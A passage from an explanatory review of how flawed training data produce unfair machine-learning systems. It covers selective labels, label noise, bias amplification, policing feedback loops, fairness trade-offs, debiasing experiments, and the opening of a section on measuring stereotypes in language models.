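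Removing group membership from the data can change this result. Suppose the only recorded detail is a person's neighbourhood, and biased police start searching low-risk members of B who live in a mostly A neighbourhood. These searches lower the predicted risk for the whole neighbourhood, so most of the benefit goes to A. But if the recorded details reveal a person's group almost perfectly, the reversal remains even without the group column.

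Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on records of more than 350,000 searches that New York police made between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information, and deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of police bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, the system trained on search results put fewer of them in the riskier half of the population, while the other two kinds of system put more of them there. This confirms that the effect can appear in realistic data, but because Rambachan and Roth supplied the bias themselves, the result is not evidence that real police bias takes this form.

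### What selective labels leave unknown

A developer who knew about the missing searches still couldn't work out the true rate for group A from the data. Twenty of the 50 people searched carried contraband, and any number of the other 50 might have, so the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the data yield an exact answer. People with the same recorded details must have the same average risk whether or not the decision-maker selected them, and every kind of person must have some chance of being selected. The example fails the first condition because nobody recorded who looked suspicious. If the police had recorded this, the example would fail the second condition, because they never search calm people in A.

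More data from the same officers would not help. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), people whom the experts always pass over never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. Disagreement among decision-makers is more useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies records that show who made each decision. If one officer also searched calm people in A, and met much the same people as the other officers, that officer's results would give an estimate of the missing 10%. An agency could get the same information by searching a few people at random, though this would subject innocent people to searches.

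### Random and one-sided label errors

Selective labels are missing but correct. Wrong labels have different effects, depending mainly on whether the errors are random.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) prove in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that the best classifier stays the same when every label has the same chance ρ of being flipped, whatever the person's group, details or true outcome, as long as ρ is below one half. For example, if a share η of applicants with a certain record would do good work, the share labelled as good will be ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η. With 20% of labels flipped, a true 70% appears as 62% and a true 30% as 38%. Both stay on the same side of 50%, so a system that accepts anyone more likely than not to succeed makes the same decisions as it would with correct labels.

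In practice, the developer needs enough data and a suitable method. Cannings and colleagues show that two common methods still approach the best classifier as the data grow, but a third, linear discriminant analysis, usually does not unless the two outcomes are equally common. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks are similarly tolerant with unlimited data, and finds that performance suffers when errors affect one outcome more than the other.

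Even random errors pull predicted probabilities towards 50%. A lender that approves only applicants with at least a 65% chance of repaying would wrongly reject a group whose true chance is 70% but whose predicted chance is 62%.

Errors that run in one direction and affect one group can do much more damage. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses a model in which some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels become negative. Suppose the hiring company has 90 women with strong records, of whom 60 did good work and 30 did not.

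| Labels for the 90 women | "Good work" | "Poor work" | What the most accurate classifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 | 30 | Accepts women with strong records |
| A third flipped at random, in both directions | 50 | 40 | Accepts them |
| A third of the good work labelled poor | 40 | 50 | Rejects them |

The one-sided errors are fewer, 20 instead of 30, but they reverse the majority. If women with weak records did even worse, the classifier would now reject every woman while still accepting men with the same strong records. The majority reverses at a flip factor of 0.25, so a modest bias in the supervisors' ratings can exclude all women. Missing files can have the same effect. If the company lost two-thirds of the files of women who did good work, 20 good files would remain against 30 poor ones. Losing files regardless of how the women did would not change the proportions.

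This can happen only if the software can tell women from men. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proves more generally that a model is more likely to inherit bias from its labels the more its inputs reveal group membership. Ceccon and colleagues found the same pattern when they flipped labels in several datasets. They measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model recognised.

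In chest X-rays, which reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, flipping 20% of women's positive labels widened the gap from 1 percentage point to 9, and flipping all of them widened it to 48. In employment data that gave only weak clues to ethnicity, flipping 20% of the labels left the gap at 5 points, and flipping all of them widened it only to 9. Removing the most revealing inputs also weakened the effect of the flipped labels.

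Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness rule called equal opportunity can correct for bias in the training data. The rule requires a classifier to accept the same share of good candidates from each group, so a classifier that accepts some good men but rejects all women would break it. Under their assumptions, the most accurate classifier that obeys the rule on the biased data is also the most accurate on the true data.

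But the assumptions are demanding. Both groups must really have the same share of good candidates and be equally predictable, the flips must be random among the women who did good work, the unaffected group must be large enough, and every recorded success must be real.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong, with some good candidates recorded as bad and some bad ones as good. A classifier made to satisfy equal opportunity on these labels appears to accept 50% of the good candidates in each group. It actually accepts 50% in A and 67% in B, because some of B's recorded successes are false. Without the rule, the classifier could have accepted every good candidate in A and the same 67% in B. A company that doesn't know which kind of label error it has can therefore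 make matters worse by imposing a fairness rule.

### How a classifier enlarges a skew

A system can also be more skewed than its data, even if every label is correct. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of women who work in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If 70% of the women are nurses, a classifier that always picks the more likely answer will label 100% of them as nurses.

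The classifier does this because it improves accuracy. Always answering "nurse" is right 70% of the time. Answering "nurse" at random for 70% of the photographs would preserve the split, but it would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who judges systems by accuracy alone will choose the system that always answers "nurse", even though it enlarges the skew.

Photographs usually contain some clues, which reduce the effect but may not remove it. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the most accurate classifier when the clues are independent and follow bell curves. The formula depends on how common each answer is and how many standard deviations apart the clues place the two kinds of case.

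| Distance between the two kinds of case | How often the best classifier gives the answer that is true 75% of the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 79% |
| 1 | About 89% |
| 0.5 | About 99% |

In this setting, any change to the classifier that reduced the amplification would also lower accuracy. The amplification shrinks with better clues and disappears if the two answers are equally common.

Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable reason why a model may give one answer too often. When training data are scarce, the usual training procedure gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of these clues point towards the same answer, the model will give that answer too often, even if the data are split evenly between the answers. This excess shrinks as the data grow, and developers can remove it without losing accuracy by dropping some of the weak clues.

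Stopping training too early can add to the problem. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can go through a long phase in which it has learned mainly the majority's traits, and they calculate a minimum amount of extra training needed to learn the minority's. Their proof assumes that the groups differ both in size and in how much their data vary. In controlled experiments for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found that models amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the model was meant to predict.

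The jump from 70 to 100 happens when the system turns a probability into a single answer. A system that reported "70% likely to be a nurse" for each photograph would not increase the skew. Reporting probabilities is practical for software that advises a person, but less so for software that must choose a caption or decide whom to interview.

### Feedback loops

The discussion so far has assumed that the training data stay fixed. If a system's decisions help produce its next training data, a small skew can grow with each round of training.

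*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Each day somebody draws a ball, sends a police officer to the area its colour represents and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

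Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another. Sending police in proportion to crime would put about 48% of visits in the first area and 52% in the second. Ensign and colleagues prove that the second area's share instead approaches 100%. The crime records grow like two savings accounts earning 10% and 11% interest, where the second account eventually holds nearly all the money.

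If the crime rates are equal, the system never learns that they are. The final split depends on the starting records and on chance in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

This result differs from Rambachan and Roth's, in which extra searches lowered a group's predicted risk, because the two models use different measures. Rambachan and Roth's model learned the share of searches that found contraband, whereas the urn model adds up the crimes found without dividing by the number of visits. An area that nobody visits therefore adds no crimes to the record, much as people who weren't searched were counted as innocent in the earlier example.

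Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for the number of visits. Suppose police visit one area 900 times and another 100 times, and find crimes on 10% of visits to each. They will record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The correction discards 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine in each. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with this correction, their urn model settles on the true ratio of the crime rates.

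Crimes that residents report also limit the feedback loop, because these reports don't depend on where police are sent. Suppose two areas have true crime rates of 10% and 30%, and the system gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the second area would get about 82% of the police, though it has only 75% of the crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, its share of police would differ from its share of crime by only about one percentage point.

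All of this assumes that residents report crime, and officers find it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, and say their remedy might fail in that case. The urn model also uses only counts, while real systems may use other information.

Taori and Hashimoto studied a loop in which, each round, people label m new examples, the latest model labels k more, and the developer trains the next model on all the data so far. If each model adds at most δ to the bias of its training data, the total added bias is at most δ(m + k)/m after any number of rounds. That limit is 2δ when people and models label equal numbers of examples, and 10δ when models label nine for every one that people label.

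The limit is reassuring when δ is small, as it is for a system that reproduces the proportions in its data. For the classifier that turned 70% into 100%, δ is 30 points, and the limit is too loose to guarantee anything. The limit also depends on a steady supply of human labels that are no more biased than the original ones. People who copy the model's answers, or come to share its assumptions, would not provide such labels.

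### Why perfect data still leave a choice

Suppose a court has data with no errors, gaps or selective labels, and uses it to build a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The defendants belong to two groups. The base rate, or share who reoffend, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Every defendant gets a score of either 80% or 20%. The score is calibrated in both groups, meaning that exactly 80% of the people scored at 80% reoffend, and exactly 20% of those scored at 20%. The court treats a score of 80% as high risk.

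| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 80% | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Scored 20% | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly called high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly called low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

An innocent-minded member of A is more than three times as likely as one of B to be wrongly called high risk, although the score means the same for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a formula:

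FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be called high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so if the rating was equally reliable for both, at least one kind of error rate had to differ.

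In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related result for the scores themselves. A calibrated score can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders, only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. This holds even if the developer knows the true risk for every combination of recorded details, so collecting more examples would not help. Recording details that made prediction nearly perfect would help, but such details are rarely available for human behaviour.

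The conflict in these theorems arises when one output has to be calibrated and also have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, if the developer designs the score for a particular cut-off and the data are informative enough. The theorems therefore don't prove that calibration and equal error rates can never go together, though people often read them that way.

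In the example, with a cut-off of 50%, the court could randomly reclassify about 16 of A's high scorers as low risk and six or seven of B's low scorers as high risk. Recalculating each group's scores would keep them calibrated. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 14% and a false negative rate of about 46%. But total mistakes would rise from 40 to about 54, and some people would be labelled high risk at random. These drawbacks could be smaller with more informative data. Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removed the difference in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated.

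Other fairness conditions conflict less. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, note that a score can be calibrated and also rank people who reoffend above people who don't equally well in both groups. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets that found many models approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible measures. How much this helps depends on how large a difference still counts as approximately fair, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conditions they studied still conflict when small differences are allowed.

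Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that whenever two groups' data differ, a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another. The theorem doesn't show that the failed test would matter to anyone, so a short list of well-chosen measures may still be adequate for a given decision.

Some researchers would not equalise false positive rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that these rates differ whenever base rates do, even if a system treats everyone of equal risk alike, so the gap is a poor sign of unfairness. In the example, every defendant scored at 80% gets the same treatment, and A has more wrongly flagged people because it has more people at that score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the measure to suit the decision, with equal false positive rates for detention, where a mistake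 locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads.

The choice also depends on whether the difference in base rates is real. Courts usually know about arrests, not crimes, so if police watch group A more closely, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk. Equalising the error rates might then correct part of this label bias, but if the records are accurate, it would mostly add mistakes. The theorems take the recorded base rates as given, so telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys about crimes the police never recorded.

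## Experiments on prediction and image systems

Flawed data can affect a system's behaviour in several ways, and the engineers who build the system could add their own biases or notice and correct those in the data. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) used a randomised trial to separate the influence of the data from that of the engineers.

### A trial with 400 engineers

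About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a system to predict people's scores in a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then used the system to predict scores for 20,000 people who were not in the training data. About 80% were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers.

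The researchers assigned the engineers to four groups at random.

| Training data | Help for the engineers |
|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None |
| Sound sample | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed sample | The same reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting skewed samples |

The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" with a selection bias against women, in line with stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. The 20,000 people in the test group were a representative sample. All had taken the same standardised OECD test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score, which is rarely possible in hiring. The researchers also gave the systems pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex.

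Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers with the sound sample built less biased systems, but a third of the benefit came from their working more hours and responding more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. A company that compared two datasets by running the same software on both would miss this part of the benefit.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. A system that scores every woman 10 points too low is biased against women. If it instead scored half of them 10 points too low and half 10 points too high, its errors would be just as large on average, but they would be variance, with no overall bias against women.

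Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their systems were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. This is discouraging for policies that rely on telling engineers about flaws in their data.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased systems. However, two men's systems tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging predictions from a man's system and a woman's cancelled out more errors than averaging predictions from two men's systems.

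The test scores were correct and only the choice of people was skewed, so the trial shows the effect of a poor sample, not of label bias. No group received both sound data and guidance. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of the results may be specific to their setting.

### Adding examples from an under-represented group

The most direct remedy for a skewed sample is to include more of the people it lacks. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained systems to recognise 14 diseases, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the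 pattern with three types of neural network and a second collection of X-rays.

The researchers measured performance separately for men and women. Their measure was the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Systems trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when women made up 25% of the training data, average performance on women was significantly lower than with an even split.

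A system trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as one trained only on women, and about as well on men as one trained only on men. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not detectably worsen performance on women, but replacing three-quarters of them did. This suggests that a group needs enough examples, and that further examples of the same kind add little. The result supports the coverage meaning of "representative", although how many examples are enough will differ between tasks.

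The labels in the main collection came from software that read radiologists' reports, so the experiment cannot show whether the original diagnoses were equally reliable for both sexes. The collection was originally 43.5% female, so the experiment shows what a severe imbalance would do rather than revealing a fault in that dataset.

Researchers seldom test whether collecting new data makes AI systems fairer. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of ways to improve fairness by changing a system's data. In 35, researchers reworked existing data, and only six dealt with acquiring new data. Five of those six covered new examples, and the other discussed new details about people and new labels but gave no practical method for collecting them. No study combined the two approaches. Deck and colleagues think cost is the likely reason so few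 studies deal with new data, since a company must pay for the data before it knows whether they will help.

Synthetic data may be a cheaper way to fill the gap, but their popularity in research is weak evidence that they work. In 20 of the 41 studies, researchers generated artificial examples or otherwise expanded the data's coverage of rare cases. Deck and colleagues class this as reworking existing data, because the generator learns from the records already in the file. They warn that reworking may not be enough when the original data lack coverage. They also report that most studies they reviewed evaluated fairness in limited depth.

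The hypothetical hiring company could use its 50 women's files to generate 5,000 artificial ones. Training on these might stop the software from ignoring women, but they would be variations on the same 50 careers and ratings. They would be especially misleading as test data. If the software were wrong about 10% of women, the standard error formula would give 0.4 percentage points for 5,000 files, but the company would still have data on only 50 real women, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points.

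### Image systems that enlarge a skew

A system can enlarge a skew in its data because guessing the more common answer often improves accuracy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured how far this happens with photographs of people doing everyday activities. For each activity, they calculated

b = c(activity, woman) / [c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)],

where c is the number of pictures that show the activity and a person of that sex. They compared this share in the training labels with the share in the system's predictions for new pictures. For cooking it rose from 67% to 84%. For "serving", women's share rose from 60% to 88%. Men made up 88% of the people "tuning" something in the training data and 100% in the predictions.

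The skew towards one sex increased by an average of 5 percentage points for activities that leaned towards either sex, and by 3.6 points in a second task, recognising objects. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Fewer than half of the activities (46%) showed any increase.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the training data. Their algorithm processes the predictions for all the new pictures together. If women's share of an activity differs from their share in the training data by more than 5 percentage points, it lowers the scores of the combinations of gender and activity that appear too often and predicts again, for up to 100 rounds. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of performance. For cooking, women's predicted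 share fell only from 84% to 80%.

The method needs a large batch of pictures, because a single photograph has no sex ratio to correct. It also uses the training data's ratio as its target, so if the training pictures exaggerate how much cooking women do, the corrected predictions will too. The method addresses amplification but leaves historical bias and representation bias in place.

An alternative is to balance the data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) discarded pictures from two collections until each label appeared equally or almost equally often with men and women. They then trained systems to recognise objects or activities, but not anyone's sex.

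To measure bias, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to guess the sex of the person in a picture from the first system's output alone. The test pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also had a model guess from the correct labels, after they had added enough random mistakes to make the labels as inaccurate as the system's output. They measured amplification as the difference between the two success rates.

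| Training pictures | Men and women | Sex guessed from system's output | Sex guessed from labels | Amplification | Recognition score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original | 16,225 and 6,601 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points | 58.2 |
| Objects, balanced | 3,078 of each | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points | 48.2 |
| Activities, original | 14,199 and 10,102 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points | 41.0 |
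| Activities, balanced | 7,342 of each | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points | 34.6 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing a person's sex, but the amplification did not shrink. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures contain unlabelled clues. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a system may learn to associate children with cooking. Since children also appear more often with women, it will predict cooking more often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data.

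Balancing did help somewhat in the object pictures, where the success rate for guessing sex from the system's output fell from 70.5% to 63.2%. The measure may also overstate amplification, because the model that guessed from the system's output had detailed scores, while the one that guessed from labels had only yes-or-no answers. Much of the loss in recognition probably came from having fewer pictures, since the balanced object set kept only 27% of the originals. A developer who balanced the set by adding pictures of women might avoid most of that loss.

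Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a system only for recognising objects or activities. They added a penalty whenever a second network could predict the person's sex from the system's internal representation of the picture. This pushes the system to discard clues about sex while keeping information useful for the task. The change cut amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Blurring or masking the people in the pictures gave a worse trade-off.

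The X-ray experiment is compatible with these results because it measured something different. Larrazabal and colleagues found that balanced data helped the system recognise disease equally well in women and men. Wang and colleagues tested whether the system associated objects and activities with one sex. Balancing the recorded labels could not remove associations that came from unrecorded details.

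### Reweighting, discarding data and changing the objective

Balancing works better when developers can identify the misleading clue and balance the data on it directly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) examines four datasets that contain misleading clues. One has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Blond women appear in 22,880 of the photographs and blond men in only 1,387, so a system can score well overall by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, even though it will then often be wrong about blond men.

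In the other datasets, the background of a picture is a clue to a bird's species, a word such as "never" is a clue that two sentences contradict each other, and mentions of certain social groups are a clue that an online comment is abusive. Idrissi and colleagues divided each dataset by both label and clue. The photographs, for example, fall into four groups: blond women, blond men, other women and other men. They measured each system's accuracy on the group it handled worst.

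They compared ordinary training with several remedies. Reweighting shows the system examples from every group equally often, which means repeating those from small groups. Discarding cuts each group to the size of the smallest. A third remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps all the data but changes the training objective. Instead of minimising the average error over everyone, it tries to minimise

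max over groups g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the errors in group g),

where n_g is the number of examples in the group. In practice it gives more weight, as training proceeds, to whichever groups currently have the largest errors.

| Accuracy in the worst group | Celebrities | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
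| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

All three remedies helped, and their results were statistically indistinguishable except on sentence pairs, where group DRO did much better. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words appear in too few sentences in that dataset to dominate what the system learns. Balancing removes this weak clue but discards most of the data, which does more harm than removing the clue does good.

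In the celebrity photographs, discarding pictures to balance the groups improved results for the worst group, even though it left only 1,387 pictures in each of the four groups, 3.4% of the total. It was also seven times faster than group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the usual advice to collect more data, at least when the aim is to help the worst group. They add that the tasks may have been easy enough to learn from few examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, a theoretical paper from 2022, partly explains the result. It proves that balancing groups by discarding data can help a common type of classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly frequent.

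Discarding examples to balance the labels alone did worse than ordinary training. When Idrissi and colleagues made the numbers of blond and non-blond people equal without regard to sex, and did the same for the other datasets, average worst-group accuracy fell to 69.6%. They think discarding can easily remove the few examples from the smallest groups. Reweighting by label, which discards nothing, raised the average to 76.2%. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) also warns that discarding examples at random to balance the labels may have undesired effects on fairness.

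Reweighting needs more careful training than discarding. A large neural network can eventually memorise every training example, after which the weights make little difference. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only versions with weak safeguards against memorising, such as those trained without early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points in the worst group, group DRO lost about 10, and discarding lost 1.5.

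How developers chose the final version of a system mattered more than any of these remedies. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead of accuracy in the worst group, accuracy in that group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, while the best remedy had raised it by only 7. A company with limited access to sensitive data could therefore do more good by recording group membership in the examples it uses to compare versions than in the whole training set.

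These experiments do not show how much accuracy the larger groups lost. They also treat the labels as correct. If the hiring company gave more weight to its women's files, the supervisors' unfair ratings of women would count for more.

### Filling missing values and correcting labels

Many principle documents recommend cleaning data, and companies often use software to do it automatically. Guha, Khan and colleagues tested the effects in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They trained 26,400 models of three common types on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease, and compared those trained on cleaned data with those trained on uncleaned data.

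The experiments measured gaps between groups both in the share of deserving people whom a system approved (equal opportunity) and in the share of approved people who deserved it (predictive parity). In lending, equal opportunity matters more to a borrower who could repay a loan, while predictive parity matters more to a bank trying to avoid defaults.

Most models cannot handle an empty field, so the uncleaned version left out training records with missing values. The cleaned version kept these records and filled each gap with a standard value, such as the average or the most common answer. Guha and colleagues tried 108 combinations of dataset, group, model and gap-filling method.

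| Effect of filling gaps instead of deleting records | Accuracy | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 43.5% | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| No significant change | 43.5% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Worse | 13.0% | 37.0% | 22.2% |

Filling in missing values improved accuracy much more often than it reduced it, but it worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. A team that checked only accuracy would miss this harm. In four of six comparisons, disadvantaged groups had more missing values, so more of their data was filled in. That may explain part of the harm, since an average for the whole dataset can be a poor guess for a member of a small group.

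*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) argues that both deleting and altering incomplete records can bias a sample and so affect the system's fairness. The effect also depends on which groups are compared. When Guha and colleagues compared people with two advantages, such as white men, to people with two disadvantages, such as Black women, filling in missing values improved fairness.

Replacing unusual numbers had worse results. The software replaced values far from the rest with a typical value, which usually reduced accuracy and seldom improved fairness. An unusually high income, for example, may be a typing error or may be correct. Across all types of suspected error, the detection methods sometimes flagged large shares of the data, up to 51% of the records in one group. Nobody could check whether the flagged records were wrong, because the datasets no longer identified the people in them.

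To clean the labels, Guha and colleagues used confident learning, the method that found wrong labels in ImageNet. They reversed every label it flagged in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy improved in most cases. The cleaning was also very likely to improve equal opportunity but worsen predictive parity, and both effects were stronger for people with two disadvantages.

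Automatic label correction helped deserving applicants whom a system would otherwise reject, but it made the success rate less even among those the system approved. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision being made. The experiment does not show that the method can repair label bias, because confident learning tends to miss mistakes that people make consistently. If the test labels had the same bias, it would not show up in the accuracy figures.

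The order of the cleaning and fairness steps can also matter. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019), researchers added duplicates and malicious examples to two datasets, then tried to remove them and make the data fairer. On one dataset, the result was less fair when the fairness step came before the cleaning. For example, suppose a company balances its file at 500 men and 500 women, then discovers that 200 of the women's records are copies. Removing them leaves 500 men and 300 women, so the company has to balance the file again.

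### Accuracy on biased labels

Several of these remedies seem to reduce accuracy, but part of that reduction may not be real if the test labels are biased. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that measurements of both accuracy and fairness are unreliable when made on biased data.

In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 women did good work, but supervisors recognised only 30 of them. Measured against the supervisors' ratings, software that identified all 40 would be 90% accurate, and software that copied the supervisors would be 100% accurate. Correcting the bias would therefore raise true accuracy by 10 percentage points but appear to lower it by the same amount.

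Leininger and colleagues propose removing the bias from the data and then testing the system on data that represent a "fair world". They expect accuracy and fairness to improve together on such data, and different measures of fairness to agree. Chouldechova's formula gives some support to the second idea, because her measures no longer conflict when the groups have the same base rate. But nobody can observe a fair world. The company could check the supervisors' ratings by asking other people to judge the same work without knowing who did it. To correct for historical bias, it would have to estimate how women's careers would have gone in a fairer company, and people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

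The argument also applies less to tasks like recognizing objects in photographs. Whether a photograph contains a banana does not depend on a supervisor's opinion, so the drop in accuracy when Wang and colleagues discarded pictures was probably real.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment with a hiring system that learned from a company's biased and inconsistent past decisions about applicants for office jobs. Candidates the system selected were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The improvement came from applicants whom people had judged in a biased and inconsistent way, most of whom had unconventional backgrounds.

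This seems to conflict with the engineers' trial, in which biased data were the main source of biased predictions. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* attributes the difference to the recruiters' inconsistency. When recruiters disagree, the company gets results for some applicants whom other recruiters would have rejected, much as police officers who search different kinds of people produce results for a wider range of people. A system can learn from these results that the usual rejections were mistaken.

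Cowgill's model predicts that software can remove a past bias only if the human decisions it was trained on were noisy enough, and that otherwise it will copy the bias or make it worse. A company could look for this noise before training by checking how often its recruiters reached different decisions about similar applicants. Consistency is normally a sign of good data, but software trained on consistently biased decisions has only the bias to learn from.

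## Experiments on language models

Language models learn from unlabelled text, so they learn stereotypes from the ordinary wording of billions of sentences. If web pages use "she" near "nurse" more often than near "engineer", a model that predicts the next word well will reproduce that pattern to some extent. Many developers accept this and train on broad text, expecting to correct the model's behaviour later.

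Much of the evidence linking a model's bias to features of its training text is correlational. To show that the text caused the bias, researchers have to change the text, train the model again and compare the results. This is expensive, so most such experiments use small models.

### Comparing the probabilities of paired sentences

A language model assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive word. Two common tests of stereotyping, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, rely on this. They contain pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the first sentence claims that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second claims the same of young people. The bias score is the share of pairs for which

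log P(stereotyped sentence) / length > log P(other sentence) / length.

P is the model's probability for the sentence. Dividing by length keeps a longer sentence from being ranked lower just because each extra word lowers its probability. A score of 50% means that the model leans neither way overall.

However, models do not start at 50% on every topic. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested a model before any training, when it could not have learned a stereotype. It scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs overall and only 21% on the pairs about religion, probably because of differences in wording or length between the paired sentences. The change in a score during training is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

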